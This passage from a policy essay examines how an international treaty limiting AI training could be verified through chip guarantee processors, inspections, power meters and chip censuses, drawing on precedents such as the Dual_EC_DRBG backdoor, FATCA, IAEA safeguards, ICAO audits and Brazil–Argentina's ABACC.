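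The third route needs the least cooperation. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor, both processors do the same calculation, and the device accepts the result only if the two match. A false report would then get through only if both processors produced the same false result. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price, which they think buyers could bear.

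However, a processor made to disagree could lock up a rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors and a majority vote, but if there are only two blocs, someone has to decide who makes the third. The processors would also need an enclosure that both sides trust, or several nested enclosures from different makers. India could rely on the arrangement as long as Washington and Beijing did not collude. That is probably a safe assumption on most subjects, but less safe for a rule that would keep every other country behind them.

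This third route makes origin more important. Two identical processors from the same American factory would be much less reassuring than one from Arizona and one from Shanghai, even if all the designs were public.

### A published standard that people distrusted

A published design can still be impossible to clear of suspicion. One example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers need to make secret keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) championed it, and NIST, the US standards agency, adopted it in 2006. Anyone could read the standard, but it included fixed numbers, or constants, with no explanation of where they came from.

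In August 2007 two cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that the constants were mathematically related to a second, secret set of numbers. Anyone who knew the secret set could predict the generator's output after seeing 32 bytes of it. Whoever chose the constants could have created both sets together. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, pointed out that nobody could tell whether anyone had the secret numbers, and that NIST could not prove that nobody did. He was also puzzled that the NSA would put a backdoor somewhere so public, in a generator about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

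The standard stayed in place for another six years. In September 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, the New York Times reported that the agency had put a back door in the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). NIST immediately advised against using the generator. NIST (2014) then dropped it from a draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and NIST (2015) announced the formal removal.

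Outsiders found the weakness within about a year because they could read the standard, which partly supports the case for open designs. But they could not learn from it whether anyone held the secret numbers. To judge that, they had to consider who had chosen the constants and what that agency might want, and an open design is supposed to make such questions unnecessary.

An appendix to the standard offered a simple remedy. Users could generate new constants with another secure generator and publish the starting value, so that anyone could repeat the calculation. This was optional, and Schneier guessed that most users would skip it. A treaty could make it compulsory and require a similar public explanation for every otherwise unexplained number in a guarantee processor. It is harder to see how engineers could do this for the shape of an enclosure or the position of a sensor, so joint design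 would be more valuable there.

### What the factory actually makes

A factory could depart from even a perfect design. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have inspectors from each major bloc watch production, and have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. They would also examine a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, much more closely, including by taking detailed images of the chips.

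If inspectors test a share *p* of all devices, and an attacker has compromised *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 chips are compromised and 1 in 1,000 is sampled, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. For 3,000 chips it is about 95 per cent. An attacker who needs a whole data centre of compromised chips would probably get caught, but one who needs only ten would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping. Ten chips would not be much use for a large secret training run, but Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful AI model.

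The 63 per cent figure holds only if the attacker cannot influence which devices the inspectors pick and the test detects every compromised chip it examines. If the test detected only half of them, the chances of catching the two batches would fall to about 39 and 78 per cent. Aarne and Petrie would let inspectors save money by doing the most thorough imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, and only imaging could reveal the change, they would catch the batch of 1,000 less than 10 per cent of the time.

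Recent research suggests that imaging can also miss some changes completely. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) studied microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. In all four, they found standard building blocks that looked the same but did different things. Sampling more chips would not reveal a change that the test cannot detect. The researchers caution that their finding applies to the kind of images they used, and that more expensive imaging or electrical tests might do better.

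Designers can also remedy the problem by identifying the look-alike blocks in advance and avoiding them, without making the chip much larger or slower. The problem was by far the worst in the most advanced of the four technologies. This may be a reason to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip made with older technology, which would also be easier for a country like India or Brazil to examine in its own laboratories.

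### Updates and keys

After the experts approve a device, its owner will still need to install software updates, if only to repair flaws. An update can change what the device reports or whom it reports to, so the experts would have to review each one, sometimes within days if attackers were already exploiting the flaw it repairs. Sharing authority over updates, as the parties might do in a handover, would settle who has to approve them but would not make the code quicker to check.

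A device can report a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which inspectors can compare with the fingerprint of the version they approved. But the device's own low-level software produces this fingerprint. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that malicious software at that level could hide itself, and that inspectors might have to open some chips and scan the memory where the low-level software is stored.

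Keys are a harder problem for an open design because they have to stay secret. If a factory created the keys and kept copies, it could make another machine impersonate the chip, and checking the published design would not reveal this. Each chip could instead create its own key internally, so that nobody had a copy, but it would need unpredictable random numbers. A random number generator with a weakness like the one suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG might let an outsider work out the keys.

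Someone would also have to keep the list of genuine devices and hold the key that authorises their software. The company that sells a chip normally holds that key now. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could cancel the company's key and have a verifier of their choice authorise the software instead. The change is technically routine, though Nvidia would object.

### Smugglers and governments

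Aarne and Petrie note that a mechanism for enforcing one country's export controls does not need to be internationally trustworthy. The US government can rely on Nvidia's account of what its software does, and does not have to convince a Chinese company that the software is not spying on it. The software-based methods that the Chip Security Act would allow are well suited to this kind of enforcement.

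Those methods may be too weak for a treaty. Petrie and Aarne judge that software checks based on current chips' security features would probably fail against a sophisticated opponent with unlimited physical access. For example, attackers can sometimes make a chip accept unauthorised software by disturbing its power supply at the right moment. Baker and colleagues found the record of such security features mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

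No enclosure is likely to keep every government out forever, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that none needs to. The paper classifies 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and considers three kinds of attacker: companies avoiding costs, well-funded non-state groups, and governments with specialised chip laboratories. A mechanism has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and other private groups. If a government tampers with it, the mechanism should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as seals do at nuclear sites.

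This is a sensible standard for a treaty on large training runs. Editing chips one by one under a microscope is too slow for a government that needs thousands of altered chips, so the paper regards a back door added during design or manufacturing as the more serious threat. But tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the seals, so a treaty would need to give inspectors regular access to data centres in China and the United States.

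The mechanisms most important for a treaty are the least ready. The paper rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, but finds that securely counting a chip's operations, or proving how a company trained a model, still requires research. Money spent on catching smugglers might therefore produce a good location system but do little to develop the mechanisms that matter more for a treaty.

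### Checks that do not rely on a rival's chip

China could also measure an American chip from outside, without having to trust it. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the think tank RAND, describe six largely separate layers of verification, only one of which depends on security features inside the AI chips. Two others use external devices, one kind to record data passing between chips and another to measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

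Suppose a company declares a training run that should have used 20 megawatts for three months, but the meters at its data centre recorded 30. The inspectors would ask what the other 10 megawatts were for. They could also check that the declared run was genuine by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on separate computers and comparing the results. The inspectors would supply and secure these computers, while the host country would guard the building and control what information left it, so neither side would have to trust the other completely.

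External devices have two big advantages for a treaty. India could build its own power meters or buy them from a country it trusts. The same meters could also monitor a rack of Huawei chips, which a rule for allied chips would not cover.

Devices outside the chip also have weaknesses. A meter could contain hidden spying equipment, so the host would want to inspect it, though it is much simpler than an AI chip. Measurements from outside are imprecise, and a small secret project might fall within the margin of error. Greater precision could require millions of sensors, one for every chip. The best devices for recording data between chips would need changes to networking hardware that its makers keep secret. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually trust a combination of layers, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

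The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. They would work the same way whoever made the chips, but they depend on employees being willing to report a violation that their own government had ordered. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. These layers would be most useful in a large project, where many people would have to keep the secret.

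None of these devices can report on a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that, as violations require less computing, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail. It cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but matched only 15 per cent to specific data centres. That survey looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

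Aarne and Petrie suggest finding the rest through a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. Nvidia and the US Commerce Department would probably have the best records of chips exported under the Chip Security Act. Other governments could inspect every device on the list but would still have to rely on the Americans for a complete list.

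## Regimes that began under US pressure

All three views are predictions about a system that nobody has built. But the United States has pressed other countries to accept its checks on bank accounts, nuclear reactors and airlines before, and each time an international system followed. It failed in 1982, when it tried to extend its export controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline and gave up in less than five months. An official deciding whether to trust a chip system would want to know what Washington threatened in these cases, who ended up in control, whether the United States accepted the same duties, and whether states outside the first group joined.

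### Bank accounts

Americans owe US tax on income from money they keep abroad, but the US tax authority, the IRS, cannot easily see foreign accounts. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which President Obama signed on 18 March 2010, presses foreign banks to register with the IRS and agree to report their American customers' accounts. According to The Tax Adviser, an American accountants' magazine, anyone sending certain payments from the United States to a bank that refuses must withhold 30 per cent. A Swiss bank that refused could receive only $7 million of the $10 million in interest it was due on American bonds. It could avoid the tax by giving up its American investments, but few large banks could afford to do that.

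Many banks could not hand over the data without breaking privacy laws at home, so from 2012 the US Treasury offered other governments agreements under which banks could report to their own tax authority, which would pass the data to the IRS. In the reciprocal version, the United States sends the other government some of what it already collects about that country's residents and promises to pursue rules that would let it send more, while in the nonreciprocal version it sends nothing. FM magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion* reports that the United States decided case by case which countries qualified for the reciprocal version.

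Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked with the G20 to produce the Common Reporting Standard, which draws extensively on the FATCA agreements, according to The Tax Adviser. About 100 jurisdictions committed to it that year. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2025) lists 129, including some that will not start exchanging data until 2028. India began in 2017, and China, Brazil and Malaysia in 2018. By 2025 China was sending account data to 81 partners, India to 87 and Brazil to 89, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025).

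The Global Forum, a body of participating tax jurisdictions, rather than the IRS, manages the system that carries the data and checks that each country can keep what it receives confidential. A country with serious gaps in its protections has to fix them before it receives any data.

The membership figures overstate how freely countries joined, because the Global Forum asked its richer members and all financial centres to commit to a date. Poorer countries without a financial centre are better evidence, since they could choose their own timetable. So far 24 of them have volunteered a date and 42 have not. Those that volunteered presumably expect to benefit from the data. The others can apparently stay out without serious harm, although some may lack the staff and computers to take part. This suggests that a standard that began with an American threat came to attract at least some states that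 nobody was threatening.

The United States stayed outside the standard and still relies on FATCA. In 2012, International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world* quoted an "end goal" of a convention for exchanging tax information globally. *The US can be blacklisted under the OECD's new rules*, by Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, quotes a declaration the United States signed in May 2014 to implement the new standard "on a reciprocal basis". More than twelve years later, it has not done so. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who plans to accept American control of a chip system now in return for a promise to share it later.

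The standard survived without the United States because countries exchange the data in pairs. Germany can learn about its residents' accounts in Singapore whatever the United States does. The OECD has no figures for Russian exchanges after 2021, and the other countries kept exchanging data. A treaty on AI training could not work like this, because without the United States it would not cover the largest concentration of AI chips in the world, and China would have little reason to accept limits.

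### Nuclear reactors

In the 1950s the United States began offering reactors and fuel to other countries on condition that American inspectors could check that nobody used them for weapons. The only threat was to refuse supply, but it was serious because the United States was then "the only substantial supplier", as an official of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, put it in October 1962.

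The State Department's *IAEA Safeguards* (1962) records a meeting at which American officials considered whether to require other countries to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead of American ones. One advantage they listed was that international inspections would reassure the world at large, while American ones reassured only the supplier. They also listed objections: some governments saw the IAEA as a political body with a slow-moving board, doubted its competence or feared for their commercial secrets, and others would not admit inspectors from hostile countries. All of these objections would come up again in talks on an AI treaty.

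The proposed policy was uneven, since it would not have applied to Euratom, its members or Britain. Officials in Washington also disagreed about whether to force the change on reluctant governments, and they generally preferred persuasion. So the original inspections are a better example of a coerced start than their transfer to the IAEA is.

Japan was the first country to make the switch. Its agreement with the United States and the IAEA, signed on 23 September 1963, dealt with several problems that a handover of chip checks would also raise ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1963). The United States suspended, but did not give up, its right to inspect everything on the IAEA's inventory, so the right would revive for any item that came off the list. Both governments received the inventory every three months.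 The IAEA needed the consent of the government concerned to share anything else it learned with another state.

Disputes would go to a tribunal, whose decision would be binding. Each party to the dispute would name one arbitrator, and those arbitrators would choose the rest. But if the IAEA's board found that a state had broken the agreement, its decision could take effect at once, without waiting for arbitration to finish. Any party could leave on six months' notice. The United States also promised not to use plutonium from the listed Japanese reactors for military purposes, and let the IAEA inspect such plutonium, or an equivalent amount, on US territory.

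In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that since 1956, before the IAEA existed, American nuclear agreements had included a clause on consulting about a transfer of inspections to an international agency. He called the American inspections an interim measure and expected an international system to be "more efficient and objective". By April 1965 the IAEA had taken over, or agreed to take over, inspections in 12 countries, and 20 American partners, including India, had accepted the principle of a transfer. The Chip Security Act contains no comparable clause. Congress could easily add one, and it would at least give Malaysia or India a provision to cite if they later sought international inspections.

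The United States had also put several of its own reactors under IAEA inspection, partly to give the inspectors practice. They visited the Yankee power reactor three times in its first eight months under the arrangement, twice without warning.

These gestures did not satisfy the countries negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its draft required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets while their American competitors escaped inspection. On 2 December President Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance". *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of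 International Security and Nonproliferation, credits this pledge and a similar British one with helping to win over important industrial countries.

The American offer took 13 years to come into force, and it was narrower than Johnson's words suggest. In December 1980 the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible facilities. The IAEA could choose which of them to inspect, but the United States alone decided what was on the list and could remove a site that took on national security work. The inspectors began with two power reactors and one fuel plant. They could not have inspected many more, because covering every eligible site in the United States and Britain would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia had proposed a compromise in which full inspections would concentrate on advanced plants and those most sensitive to foreign competition.

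This was probably enough to answer the complaint about commercial disadvantage. It could not show that the United States was obeying limits on nuclear weapons, because the NPT did not forbid the country from having them. If an AI treaty limited American training runs too, inspectors would learn almost nothing from a sample drawn from a list that Washington could edit.

After the transfer, the United States still used its exports as leverage, but now to get other countries to accept international inspections. In 1978 Congress made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear cooperation agreements with states that lacked nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An American chip law could similarly require buyers to accept checks by a treaty body, if one existed.

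The Soviet Union at first opposed IAEA safeguards but changed its position in 1963, then drafted the NPT with the United States. China joined the treaty in 1992. Brazil joined in 1998, some years after it and Argentina had set up a joint inspection agency. India has never joined, mainly because it considers the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair, though it accepts IAEA inspectors at some of its plants. More accurate or more independent inspectors would not remove India's objection, because it objects to the treaty's rules.

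### Airlines

In the early 1990s, after several crashes involving foreign airlines, American officials began to doubt that other governments were supervising their airlines properly. In August 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to assess that supervision, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*. It assesses each country's regulator, not individual airlines. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start flying to the United States, and those already flying there cannot expand their service.

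The legal basis is the 1944 Chicago Convention, under which an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. Detra (2006), in *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, gives the example of Togo. The United States cannot make Togo meet its obligations under the convention, but it can keep Togolese aircraft out. In 1994 the FAA began publishing its findings, which added embarrassment to the commercial penalty. By April 2006 it had published assessments of 99 aviation authorities, and 22 had fallen short.

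The standards the FAA used came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and states that had joined the Chicago Convention were already supposed to follow them or report where they differed. So governments that objected to the American programme mostly objected to who did the checking. Detra quotes the law professor Paul Dempsey, who summarised the mood as "no single nation should be their policeman". Governments have not agreed on such standards for AI chips, so India would have to argue with the United States about the rules as well as about who does the inspecting.

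ICAO first responded in March 1996, when it began assessing states that volunteered and kept the results confidential. The first 45 assessments revealed so many problems that the heads of the world's aviation authorities, meeting in Montreal in November 1997, called for regular and mandatory audits of every member. ICAO's assembly agreed in 1998, and the audits began in January 1999. They are not fully mandatory, because each state still signs a memorandum before the auditors arrive. Even so, ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 member states, or 97 per cent of its membership, by January 2025.

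The United States accepted the same ICAO audits as other states. Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008) reports that the United States scored well above the world average of 56, and that ICAO had created the programme at American urging. The Air Current reports that a later audit found no significant safety concerns at the FAA. Of the successful cases, this one came closest to treating the United States and other states equally.

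The United States also gave up very little. The FAA still runs its own assessments, as its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains, and can still restrict a country's airlines based on the results. In January 2014 it downgraded India, whose airlines could not add American routes until the FAA restored the rating in April 2015. ICAO's audits gave other states a second assessment that they had a part in governing, but did not protect them from the FAA's.

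Aviation was also an easy subject for audits. Every government wants its citizens to land safely, and the standards seem to help. Detra cites a 1997 study in which countries that did not meet them had about eight times the fatal accident rate of countries that did. An aviation audit may embarrass a ministry, but it is unlikely to help anyone plan an attack, as a map of a country's AI chips could.

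### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, West European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from taking part. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors for the pipeline's compressors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

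European companies could still do much of the work, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made oil and gas equipment under American licences. In an oral history published by ADST, a diplomatic history association, an American diplomat recalled "a huge and bloody internal administration debate" before the decision. The rules took effect on 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982). Their logic was similar to that of the foreign direct product rule.

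The European Community (1982) objected formally on 12 August and called on Washington to withdraw the rules. Four of its members, France, Britain, West Germany and Italy, told their companies to honour their contracts. The newspaper report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S* describes how the French freighter Borodine left Le Havre for Riga later that month with three compressors on board, and how the United States cut off exports of American goods and technology to the two companies responsible. Within about a week Washington was backing down. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reports that the Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan, considered the penalties too sweeping.

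Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November. He presented this as part of an agreement among the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France publicly denied having joined any such agreement, according to The Press' *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982). As Cogswell points out, Reagan withdrew the controls before a court could settle whether they were legal.

The Europeans benefited from acting together, and their companies already had much of what they needed. The French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, for instance, held a licence to make General Electric's rotors. The Europeans could also point to an American double standard, since the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Banks facing FATCA had no such advantages. They needed American markets every day, and most of their governments chose to negotiate.

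ASML depends on American light sources, so its position is more like the banks', and the Dutch government has not ordered it to defy the United States. But the Dutch have European support, and the Center on Global Energy Policy (2019) suggests that the relative harmony of later transatlantic sanctions policy may have been the exception. If the MATCH Act passes, allies are likely but not certain to comply.

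### Handovers and copies

| | Bank accounts | Nuclear reactors | Airlines | Siberian pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington threatened | A 30% tax on certain payments from the United States | Refusal to supply reactors and fuel | No new or expanded flights to the United States | Loss of American goods and technology |
| Who took control | The Global Forum oversees the common standard; the IRS still runs FATCA | The IAEA | ICAO runs the universal audits; the FAA still runs its own assessments | Nobody, because Washington withdrew the rules |
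| Did the United States accept the same duties? | No | In part, at civil sites it chose to list | Yes, for the ICAO audits | American firms faced the ban, but grain sales continued |
| Did outside states join? | Yes, including China, India and Brazil | Most did, including China and Brazil; India stayed out of the NPT | Yes, nearly all | No |
| Main target | Americans with money abroad | States that might build their first bomb | Countries with weak airline supervision | The Soviet Union |

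The United States handed over its system only in the nuclear case. For bank accounts and airlines, it kept its own system, and other countries built an international one alongside it. Supporters of the more hopeful view of the chip rules mostly have a handover in mind. The record gives more support to a less ambitious arrangement, in which a treaty body borrows the American chip system's methods and some of its trained staff, while the Commerce Department keeps using its own records to pursue smugglers.

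Setting up a neutral copy of a US verification regime is easier than transferring the regime itself, because the United States doesn't have to give anything up. But a copy would reassure China less, because the American verifier would still operate alongside the neutral one and could act alone, as the FAA did with India.

The international systems also gave their later members something they wanted. Brazil's tax office gets data on Brazilians' foreign accounts, and a country that passes an ICAO audit can show other governments that its airlines are properly supervised. American pressure may have got these systems started sooner, but it cannot explain why a country like Rwanda volunteered for the Common Reporting Standard a decade later. A chip treaty would need to offer a similar benefit to states that own few AI chips and have no plans for huge training runs, and reliable access to chips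 is the obvious candidate.

### The cases nobody remembers

These three successes are not a random sample, because successes are easier to find. An American programme that becomes a UN audit or a global standard leaves a record of treaties, annual reports and theses. Programmes that stayed American are harder to notice as failed precedents. Since 2001, for example, the State Department has ranked other countries by their efforts against human trafficking, and a government with a bad ranking can lose American aid, but no international body has taken over the rankings. Three successes can't show how often American programmes become international without a count of the attempts, and nobody seems to have made one.

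It is also hard to know how much US pressure contributed to these regimes. EU countries were automatically exchanging some information about savings income five years before FATCA. ICAO's assembly asked for a study of multilateral monitoring in 1992, the year the FAA programme began. The IAEA's 1956 statute gave it the power to inspect. In each case, an international solution was under discussion when Washington applied pressure or soon afterwards. International checks on AI chips are under discussion too, but mostly among researchers.

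These cases show that a regime can succeed even if it began under coercion, which refutes the claim that rules made under threat will always be seen as American instruments. But an official in New Delhi could not use them to estimate how likely the chip rules are to follow the same path.

### A rival at the table

The United States did not build any of the three lasting regimes to hold back a leading rival that it later asked to join. FATCA was aimed at American tax evaders and did not single out Chinese banks. The FAA did not want to keep foreign airlines out permanently, and it restored their access once their governments improved safety oversight.

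In all three regimes, a country that accepted the checks got something in return. Japan, for example, let in inspectors and received reactors and fuel. The chip rules could work the same way for Malaysia, India or Brazil, whose companies would accept location checks in order to buy Nvidia's best processors. For those countries, the nuclear precedent is fairly encouraging. But under the current rules, accepting checks would not make China eligible to buy the chips.

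The pipeline controls were the only ones of the four aimed at a leading rival, and they collapsed. Their collapse supports only limited conclusions, because the Europeans brought them down for their own reasons and nobody considered inviting Moscow to help run them. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to communist countries, lasted from 1950 to 1994, but it never became a system that the Soviet Union could trust.

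The Soviet Union, America's main rival, opposed nuclear safeguards at first but ended up promoting them. This is a weak counterexample, because the two rivals were agreeing on a system for checking other countries. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, the NPT did not require inspections of its plants, and it was as keen as the United States to stop West Germany and others from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China might find a similar bargain on AI attractive, with location checks for smaller countries and none for themselves. India would then have the same complaint it has made about the NPT since 1968. None of these regimes is a precedent for a treaty that also limited the United States and China, with inspectors in both.

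## Regimes negotiated among equals

A treaty with inspectors in both Virginia and Shanghai would have more in common with agreements between rivals that could not force each other to sign. States are equals here if each could refuse with comparable consequences and all have the same duties once they join. Equals can still differ in size. Brazil is much larger than Argentina, and the American economy was much larger than the Soviet one, but either government in each pair could have refused to sign.

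### Two neighbours outside the treaty

Brazil and Argentina were nuclear rivals for decades. Both developed technology that could produce bomb material, and both refused to join the NPT because, like India, they considered it discriminatory. In 2005 a former Brazilian president, José Sarney, confirmed that the country's military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*.

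Neither country could impose inspections on the other, but both faced outside pressure. The United States, for example, blocked exports of fast computers to Brazil's state oil company and universities because it suspected a secret weapons programme. American pressure gave the two governments a reason to prove that their programmes were peaceful, but it did not determine how they would do so.

Argentina and Brazil built some trust before they set up any verification. Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and experts from each country soon visited the other's uranium enrichment plant. In July 1990 the governments asked their technical staff to write a common system for tracking nuclear material. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who became an officer of the resulting agency, described the process in a 1996 talk. The transcript, *Afternoon Session*, comes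 from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group.

The drafters met five or six times that year, in both Brazil and Argentina. They expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's sites, without a new agency or a role for the IAEA. In January 1991 the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear sites and materials and began trial inspections. In July, after the trials had begun, they signed the agreement that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from a research group in Aachen, credits scientists from both countries with designing the inspections.

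### How cross-inspection works

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Its secretariat chooses them from a list of experts the governments proposed. Marzo said it tried to pair a specialist in inspections with someone who ran or designed the same kind of plant, because a person who makes reactor fuel will notice an unexplained extra pipe in a fuel plant.

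The inspectors collect their seals, instruments and a copy of the last inventory from ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. At the plant they compare the operator's books with its official reports, count and weigh the material, take samples, and check the seals that earlier inspectors left. Laboratories in Argentina analyse the Brazilian samples, and vice versa. If the figures don't match and nobody can explain why, the case goes to a commission with two members from each country.

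ABACC has Argentines inspect Brazilian facilities and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, which it says keeps the results impartial. The individual inspectors are not neutral because, as Marzo pointed out, an Argentine who overlooks a Brazilian bomb programme puts Argentina in danger. The system is balanced because each side's inspectors have a strong reason to catch the other side cheating.

Some visits are unannounced. In the 1990s, Marzo's Argentine counterpart would tell him that inspectors would visit Brazil's enrichment plant within the next four weeks, and nothing more until the inspection was over. The plant was on a navy base, but the operator could delay the inspectors for no more than two hours. By 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025). Last year it had 98 inspectors and made 119 inspections, ABACC reports.

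Marzo gave two examples of access that a more distant inspectorate might have struggled to get. ABACC once asked to see an Argentine reprocessing plant that was never finished. The plant held no nuclear material, so Argentina had no duty to show it, but it let the inspectors in. In the other case, an operator refused to give inspectors some information. ABACC told its commission, a foreign minister told the president, and ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo thought the IAEA might have taken years, since its board meets only every few months.

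An insider chose these examples to make a point. But a company that refused to explain missing chips would probably give in much sooner if its own president asked.

ABACC also had American help, but the United States did not control it. The US Department of Energy trained inspectors and gave $400,000 for surveillance equipment, while Brazilians and Argentines held all the senior posts in equal numbers and took turns leading the agency.

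### How outsiders came to accept it

Other countries had reason to worry about a system run only by the two neighbours, because if both had decided to build bombs, each could have ignored what the other was doing. The same doubt would apply to Chinese and American inspectors checking each other's data centres.

Brazil and Argentina dealt with this by bringing in the IAEA. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement, which took effect in March 1994. It requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements, and requires both agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991).

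Those instructions conflict. Marzo complained that IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own radiation analysers from Vienna, to be independent, and then borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke down. Five or six people sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory to check a few kilograms of uranium. By 2021 the agencies had agreed on about forty sets of procedures for using equipment jointly, according to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021). They share instruments but draw separate conclusions. A treaty body for AI chips could work with national inspectors in the same way, provided it kept the raw readings and could test the instruments itself.

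The four-party agreement protects secrets too. IAEA staff can study a sensitive design on the state's own premises without taking a copy away. A state can object to a particular inspector, but if it keeps refusing inspectors, the matter goes to the IAEA's board. Most disputes can go to five arbitrators. The two states and ABACC choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect the fifth. But the arbitrators cannot overrule the board if it finds that the IAEA is unable to rule out a diversion of nuclear material, so Brazil and Argentina do not have the final say on the question outsiders care about most.

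Suppliers took another 17 years to accept the system, and did so only partially. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 46 members coordinate their nuclear exports, revised its rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers would normally need an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared activities. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had signed one, but the group agreed to accept a regional system like theirs for the time being. Brazil's foreign ministry, quoted by ABACC (2011), said the group had recognised the four-party agreement as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol".

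Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, read the decision more narrowly. They think that the mutual inspections and a record without problems persuaded the suppliers, and that the suppliers did not consider the system as strong as an additional protocol. The IAEA could conclude that declared material in the two countries remained in peaceful use, but not that the countries had no undeclared material. Two of the three were US nuclear officials, but the rule supports their reading because it accepts a regional system only "pending" a protocol. An outsider judging a US-Chinese chip agreement would probably also distinguish between counting declared chips and finding hidden ones.

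### The dispute at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was about to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges that its navy had designed. When IAEA inspectors came in April, Brazil barred them from viewing much of the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design from competitors. The IAEA wanted a better view of the machines to make sure that nobody could divert uranium.

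Brazil's secrecy looked worse because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had just admitted selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and there were rumours that Brazil was hiding a design it had obtained covertly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, Washington pressed Brazil to allow full access because it feared that Iran would cite a refusal as a precedent. Thirteen years of Argentine inspections had not satisfied the IAEA or the Americans.

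The compromise that autumn let Brazil keep the most sensitive parts covered. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could shroud the centrifuges' bearings in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later sections. The IAEA would focus extra monitoring on the points where uranium gas entered and left the machines. Inspectors who knew what went in and out did not need to know how a centrifuge worked. The external meters that Baker and colleagues describe for data centres rest on the same idea.

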